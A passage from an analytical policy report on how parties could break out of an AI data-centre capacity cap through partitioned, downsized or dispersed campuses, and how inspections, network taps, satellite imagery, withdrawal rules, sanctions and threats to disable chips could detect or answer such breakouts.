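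Even with the loss, ten compliant sites would finish the small run sooner than a partitioned campus, which would need 28 days if reconnecting took 14, or a downsized campus that retrieved its stored chips, which would need 46. For the large run, a campus that retrieved its stored chips would be faster than the ten sites, at 191 days, but one that had to replace destroyed chips would take more than twice as long as the ten sites. Dispersal therefore looks like a poor way to downsize. Trucking the chips back from nine smaller sites would give other parties 57 days before the small run was complete, but the owner might be able to train across the sites without moving the chips.

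A ban on joint runs would make this route illegal but not slower. To slow it down, the parties would have to restrict the connections between sites, much as they would inside a partitioned campus, or limit each country's total computing capacity. They would also need to agree on what counts as one site. A treaty that adopted Epoch AI's rule of thumb of about 10 kilometres would let an owner put two full-sized sites 11 kilometres apart.

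### Training for longer

The owner of a capped site could also train more slowly on the permitted accelerators. Those accelerators would finish the small run in 150 days and the large one in 1,500, and a cap on size alone would allow both.

The large run becomes more practical if the owner waits for better algorithms before starting it. With the algorithmic progress assumed earlier, an owner who waited a year would have an equally capable model 865 days after the agreement began, rather than 1,500. Without a rule against large runs, other parties would have no grounds to object, even if inspectors watched the entire run.

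A limit on total computation closes this gap by making the run itself a violation, whatever hardware it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which specify limits. Two of those four restrict both speed and total computation:

| Proposal | Maximum speed | Maximum training run | Time to reach the maximum at 40 percent utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
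| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years |

Aguirre's speed limit equals the example's cap, so the example shows how that limit would work alongside one on total computation. With only the limit on total computation, the whole campus would pass 10²⁷ FLOP on day 29 of the large run and finish 121 days later. With only the cap, the run would take 1,500 days but would be legal throughout. With both, the capped site would break the agreement on day 289, with 1,211 days of work left. The small run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would stay under the ban in both proposals, although its owner would need a licence.

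A limit on training computation has to count all the computation that went into a model, wherever and whenever it took place. Otherwise a developer could train a model up to the limit, call it finished and then continue training it as a new model. The same rule would cover a run spread over ten sites.

The table below puts the alternatives together. It assumes that the owner has the chips for a new site when the halls are ready.

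| Route | Small run | Large run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten compliant sites, no loss of efficiency | 15 days | 150 days |
| Ten compliant sites, 1.5 times the computation | 23 days | 225 days |
| Unfinished campus, full on day 150 | 150 days | 285 days |
| New campus, full on day 365 | 150 days | 479 days |
| New campus at Colossus 2's pace | 150 days | 509 days |
| Capped site alone | 150 days | 1,500 days |

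Destroying chips could delay the large run by more than a year if a party has only one large site, but a party with ten would be delayed by at most 225 days, however thoroughly it had dismantled the original campus.

### Covering all the capacity

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control any capacity large enough to violate it. By that standard, an agreement that inspected only the campuses above the cap would fail, because the smaller sites together have enough capacity to violate it. They divide the task into three parts, which fit the routes discussed so far.

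| Task | Routes it has to block | Size at which enforcement breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop monitored chips from being misused | Restoring the campus, joining compliant sites, exceeding the limit at a capped site | None in principle, but costs rise as the limit falls |
| Stop new chips from escaping control | Equipping a new site | None in principle while few factories can make the chips |
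| Find existing chips that nobody declared | Training at a hidden site | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |

The last column gives what they call the enforcement breaking point, the threshold at which a policy stops working. They expect the first task to remain feasible because inspectors know where the monitored chips are and could, in the worst case, cut the power. The second is feasible because so few companies supply the chips and what goes into making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips, three companies make the memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

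Hidden chips are the weak point. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but might leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. By September 2026, Epoch AI had located sites with about 44 percent of global AI computing capacity, according to its *AI data centers*. Governments could presumably do better with inspectors and intelligence agencies.

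The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single study of satellite images, in which a program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also can't rule out that a determined country could hide a site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the example's cap, though they think this would be difficult.

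Whether a breaking point of 10,000 H100-equivalents is good enough depends on the run. A site that size has a hundredth of the example campus's capacity, so it would need 1,500 days for the small run and 41 years for the large one. It would exceed the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. After three years of the progress in methods assumed earlier, a hidden site of this size could train a model as good as the one from the small run in 56 days.

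## Would other parties notice in time, and could they respond?

A long breakout time helps other parties only if they learn of the violation early and can respond effectively. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mentions a 1989 American assessment of START, a nuclear treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Parties to a facility cap would have to do all three.

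### What would each reversal look like?

Even if the owner works fast and doesn't try to hide the work, the signs would differ a great deal between the options.

| What the owner does | Signs on the site | Signs from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts training on a grandfathered campus | Different jobs in the logs, different traffic between accelerators | Customers lose service |
| Reconnects a partitioned campus | Technicians between the parts, new cables or switches, a jump in traffic between the parts | Almost none |
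| Refills a downsized campus | Broken seals, 5,000 racks arriving, a rising chip count, up to ten times the power and heat | Trucks, and new transformers or generators if the agreement required their removal |
| Builds a new campus | Construction | Cleared land, steel frames, roofs, substations, cooling equipment |

On a downsized campus, the first sign of a breakout would probably be a broken seal, but power meter readings would soon provide stronger evidence. At 2 kilowatts each, the 40,000 permitted accelerators draw 80 megawatts. If the owner installed and switched on 4,000 more a day, power use would rise by 8 megawatts daily, or 70 percent in the first week.

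Reconnecting a partitioned site leaves inspectors less to observe. The accelerators were already running in their separate parts, so the site's total power use might barely change. A few technicians might connect enough links in a day, and if only a switch setting separated the parts, nobody would have to enter the halls. The best evidence would then be the traffic between the parts, which was far heavier in training than in inference in the July 2026 bandwidth experiment.

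A grandfathered campus might show no physical change. Customers would notice if the whole site stopped serving them, unless the company moved their requests elsewhere.

### Which means of detection are ready?

Nuclear inspectors already do much of what a facility cap would require. Under the non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), inspectors check these declarations by taking measurements on site, comparing each plant's layout with its declared design, and keeping the plant under surveillance.

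Scher and Thiergart think similar inspections of data centers could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. The same methods would work at a warehouse of removed accelerators. If the agreement required notice before chips moved, as the MIRI draft does, even one unannounced truckload would be a violation. The main obstacle is that governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable sites.

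Inspectors also have to check the site often enough. The MIRI draft has parties update their chip registers at least every 90 days, but an owner with stored chips could finish the small run on day 46, between two updates. If inspectors lived near the site, or could watch the cameras in real time, they might notice the first racks within a day.

Network taps would help with reversals that leave no physical trace. A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how two rival governments could use taps without revealing commercial secrets:

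1. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can practically recover the data. The other party receives only the hashes.
2. The owner keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it.
3. Auditors later pick some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data in a secure room on the site.
4. Computers belonging to each party separately repeat the calculation. They report a result only if they agree.

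A campus that had switched entirely to training would fail almost any such check, so auditors would need very few samples. But they would have to take them often, because a check at the end of the month would come too late for a 15-day run.

The parts for network taps are already on the market. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that installing taps would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to the cost of a data center, or $62 million to $470 million for the $31.2 billion Abilene campus. Engineers still have to work out how much light they can divert from a cable before the signal suffers, how to secure the taps, and how to fit them into a working network. On a partitioned campus, the taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed would have to go on every data cable leaving each part.

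Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the harder problem of using the traffic between accelerators to establish that a cluster ran only the workload its owner declared. They also want better models of how much power a given workload should use. A partition makes the task easier because auditors can ignore what the data means and measure only how much of it passes between the parts.

Outside parties can monitor a site by satellite without permission, but the images show buildings much better than computing. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with satellite images in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing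 completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15. After local complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

Chips are indoors, so analysts have to infer their presence from other equipment. Epoch AI's method of counting chillers and cooling towers gives a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, which has a published capacity of 300 megawatts. If a downsized campus kept its cooling plant, the count would not change when the owner refilled the halls with chips. Trucks might be visible, but FAS does not consider vehicles a significant sign of activity because they show little more than that staff are probably present. Satellite images would be more useful if the agreement had also required the owner to remove transformers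 or chillers, because workers would have to reinstall them outdoors.

Researchers disagree about how soon the more advanced tools could be ready. Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about data center computations, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries would use the same data centers for secret work. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that industry and government build hardware testbeds and a first fully verifiable data center. It also wanted intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing from outside.

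The disagreement matters most for grandfathered campuses. Inspectors can visit a site to check whether racks have returned to a hall or someone has reconnected a cable, but they need either the owner's honest records or tools that are still in development to find out what 400,000 running accelerators are computing.

### False alarms

Many of these signs also have innocent explanations. Accelerators fail, so technicians regularly enter the halls with replacements. A forklift can break a seal, and a customer with a large job can cause a surge in traffic. Cankaya points out that a failed hash check is ambiguous too, because the owner may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the auditing software may have misjudged an unusual case.

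Cankaya expects auditors to screen millions of workloads a day, so even a very reliable system would produce false alarms. If auditors screened five million a day and one in a million failed by accident, they would get five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. An agreement that treated every alarm as a violation would soon collapse. But if the parties got used to dismissing alarms as malfunctions, they might also dismiss a real one. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

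Cankaya's remedy is to test the system thoroughly before relying on it, so that both sides know which errors are common. They would also agree in advance on an investigation procedure, in which the owner reveals more at each stage until the parties can tell whether the problem was a fault or cheating. An owner who could not produce the data behind a hash would immediately fail the check. If the data existed but the repeated calculation gave a different answer, the parties would have to investigate. Cankaya leaves the details of the investigation open, partly because they are political.

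Violations of a facility cap are easier to notice because they are large and physical. A broken seal alone proves little, but together with an empty warehouse and a 70 percent rise in power use, it would leave little doubt. Inspectors could resolve many alarms by visiting the hall in question. However, the evidence is weakest in the first days, when other parties most need it.

Investigating and agreeing on a response also take time. Suppose inspectors see technicians reconnecting a partitioned campus on the first day. They need a week to rule out an innocent explanation, and governments need two more weeks to agree on a response. By then 22 days have passed, and only six remain before the small run finishes. Faster sensors would save at most a day. Agreeing in advance on an investigation procedure and on which findings justify which responses could save much more.

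### How long is the response window?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how quickly a country would need to respond if a rival broke a pause in AI development. One country leads and the other, the follower, is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue to acquire chips. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The response window is the time available to do so:

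response window = follower's catch-up time − time the leader needs to restart

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than the lag because much of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas close about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so they help less as the follower gets closer, and it has to close the rest through its own slower research. Gan took both figures from estimates by the AI Futures Project. The six-month lag is close to a real-world estimate, cited by Finke, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

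The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that resumes later therefore has more chips to close the same gap. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a one-year pause and 5.74 months after a two-year pause.

A shorter window makes monitoring more expensive, because inspectors have to find the violation sooner. Gan works out when it becomes too expensive by giving each outcome a value:

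1. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without an answer from its rival gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6.
2. If the other side discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts, and the violator gets only 1.0. At these values, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying.
3. To keep the chance at 32 percent as the window shrinks, the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring.
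4. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that. The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is down to 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
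| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

If the leader can restart at once, as the table assumes, cooperation holds until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in only 4.4 months, and the two could not sustain an agreement at all at the original monitoring cost.

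These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost without evidence, as he or she acknowledges. The model leaves out false alarms and does not cover grandfathered, partitioned or downsized campuses. It also makes debatable assumptions, such as treating being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in Gan's own simulation a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would be overtaken and still reach the most advanced AI first.

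A 32 percent chance of discovery would discourage a calculating government, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. To catch nine out of ten violations at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring. By Gan's figures, that would cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 they gain.

The response window shrinks only because computing capacity keeps growing, which is probably the most useful result for a facility cap. Such a cap does not limit the number of sites, so negotiators who wanted a stable window would also have to limit total capacity or chip production.

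### Restarting, sanctions and withdrawal

In Gan's model, a party responds to a violation by restarting its own training. It can do this without allies and without attacking anyone, but this would not stop the violator, and it would bring back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

The threat to restart also has to be credible. The values above assume that a race is only moderately dangerous, so a country that discovers a violation gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, and it would restart. In the scenario on which Gan based the rest of the model, however, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed that would rather let the rival advance than join in, and the rival could work this out. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.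 The governments most worried about AI may therefore be the least able to deter others by threatening to resume.

Finke expects that parties might respond to a breach with sanctions, the usual response to a broken treaty, or take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can both veto resolutions. If great powers have no way to halt each other's AI development, Finke thinks they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is most valuable to a country that expects to keep trading with others, and a country that expects advanced AI to make it dominant may not expect to.

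Sanctions on chips would work better against some violators than others. An owner who had destroyed the removed accelerators would have to buy replacements from the few companies that control the supply. If those companies refused to sell, the large run could take much longer than 479 days. An owner who only had to open a warehouse or reconnect cables would already have everything needed, and ordinary economic sanctions would be unlikely to have much effect within 28 or 46 days.

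A party could also withdraw from the agreement. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. Finke reasons that if a country outside the agreement starts building a large site, members need to be free to resume before it is ready. Four months is fairly short, since only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a survey Finke cites had notice periods of four months or less.

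A party that kept to the notice period would give the others more warning than most physical restrictions do. The owner of a grandfathered campus could finish the small run 15 days after deciding to, but four months' notice would give the others about 135 days' warning. The same rule would delay a party responding to someone else's violation. If it discovered the violation after 30 days and then waited four months, it could not lawfully start training until day 150, the day a grandfathered rival would finish the large run. An agreement therefore needs a separate rule that lets parties suspend their obligations as soon as they confirm a violation.

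Notice periods can also lead to disputes. Some treaties allow withdrawal only after extraordinary events, which the departing party has to explain. The United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Disabling the violator's chips

Other parties could instead try to stop the training run. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rival powers would do this even without a treaty, and called the result Mutually Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country would probably threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the project as an imminent threat to its survival, and that the threat might keep everyone from trying to build superintelligence first.

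Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that such a threat is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that the threat is self-defence, and that the country seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting coercively. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect attitudes to change. A facility cap could make the threat less arbitrary, because governments can agree on whether 5,000 racks have gone back into a hall, even though they may never agree on when an AI project has become dangerous.

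Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, countries would build a similar threat into the agreement itself, deliberately entering a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". In theory, this is the fastest response, since a government could stop the violator's training just by withholding the next "continue" message.

Forethought doubts that governments would go through with disabling a violator's chips. If the United States broke the deal and China disabled American chips, the United States would disable China's in return. Both economies would immediately and certainly lose data centers they had come to depend on, while the danger from the violator's AI might still be disputed. To prevent a quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and much of their robot-run industry. The fear of retaliation that keeps both sides from attacking in nuclear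 deterrence would here keep the victim of a violation from responding.

The plan limits the damage by letting each country keep some chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach. These reserves match the shares that countries held before the deal, about 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. China would therefore lose ground by punishing an American violation. By 2040, the plan would give China more than half as much computing power as the United States, but if both sides carried out their threats, it would be back to a tenth as much.

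The AI Futures Project's general reply to critics is that they should compare Plan A with other existing plans, not with an imaginary one that requires no hard choices. It also expects neither side would need to bomb anything, because a country that could not defend its data centers would destroy them rather than let its rival take them. Both replies have some force, but neither shows that a president would accept an economic collapse based on an inspector's report. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the violator's data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more credible but remove the last chance to catch a false alarm.

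Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any monitoring system that can also switch chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. That would protect chip owners from a rival who wanted to damage their economy for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Getting approval would also add days of discussion, which would be tolerable during a 150-day run but could use up most of a 15-day one. The violator could not be one of the approving parties, so an agreement between only two countries would need outsiders to approve a shutdown.

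### Does fast reversal make an agreement more stable?

Fast reversal would also help a party that had complied, although so far it has counted against an option because it helps violators. A government might be more willing to pause if it knew it could resume within days of discovering that its rival had cheated. The United States and Russia kept thousands of warheads in reserve under New START partly as insurance against cheating by the other side.

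Gan's model partly supports the argument. In it, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 if the leader can restart immediately, month 14.8 if restarting takes a month, and month 10.9 if it takes two. Restoring a partitioned campus with its cables removed adds 13 days to the large run, and refilling a campus with stored chips adds 41. Treating these as restart delays and interpolating between Gan's results gives about month 17 for the partition and month 13 for the stored chips. Destroying the chips and ordering new ones in the normal way adds 329 days. That would rule out an agreement from the start, because cooperation in the model requires a delay of at most five months.

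But the model assumes the violator can start at once, no matter how long the leader takes. Under a facility cap, the violator would have to restore its campus too. The table compares the large run for different pairs of campuses, assuming the other party takes 30 days to notice the violation and decide to respond.

| Violator's campus | Other party's campus | Violator finishes | Other party finishes |
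| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfathered | Grandfathered | Day 150 | Day 180 |
| Chips in storage | Chips in storage | Day 191 | Day 221 |
| Chips in storage | Grandfathered | Day 191 | Day 180 |
| Grandfathered | Chips in storage | Day 150 | Day 221 |

When both parties have the same arrangement, the violator always finishes 30 days ahead because the other party took 30 days to respond. Faster restoration does not reduce this lead. It only means the violator has a finished model sooner, which leaves less time for every other kind of response.

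A party gains from fast reversal only if its rival is slower. A party with an intact campus could notice its rival's violation, respond and still finish 11 days before the rival if the rival's chips had been in storage. But it could also break out much faster than the rival, so the rival would have good reason to refuse such a deal.

A crisis is also more dangerous if the cap can be reversed quickly. Forethought warns that a government that fears its rival will secretly break out will be tempted to do so first. The temptation is stronger when either side could finish within weeks, because waiting for better evidence might mean losing.

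Slower restoration also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a government reacted to a false alarm and discovered its error after ten days, a grandfathered campus would already have completed two-thirds of the small run, and the government's rival would probably have started a run of its own. If the government had instead been bringing chips back from storage, it would have completed only a tenth of the run, and inspectors could watch the racks go back to the warehouse.
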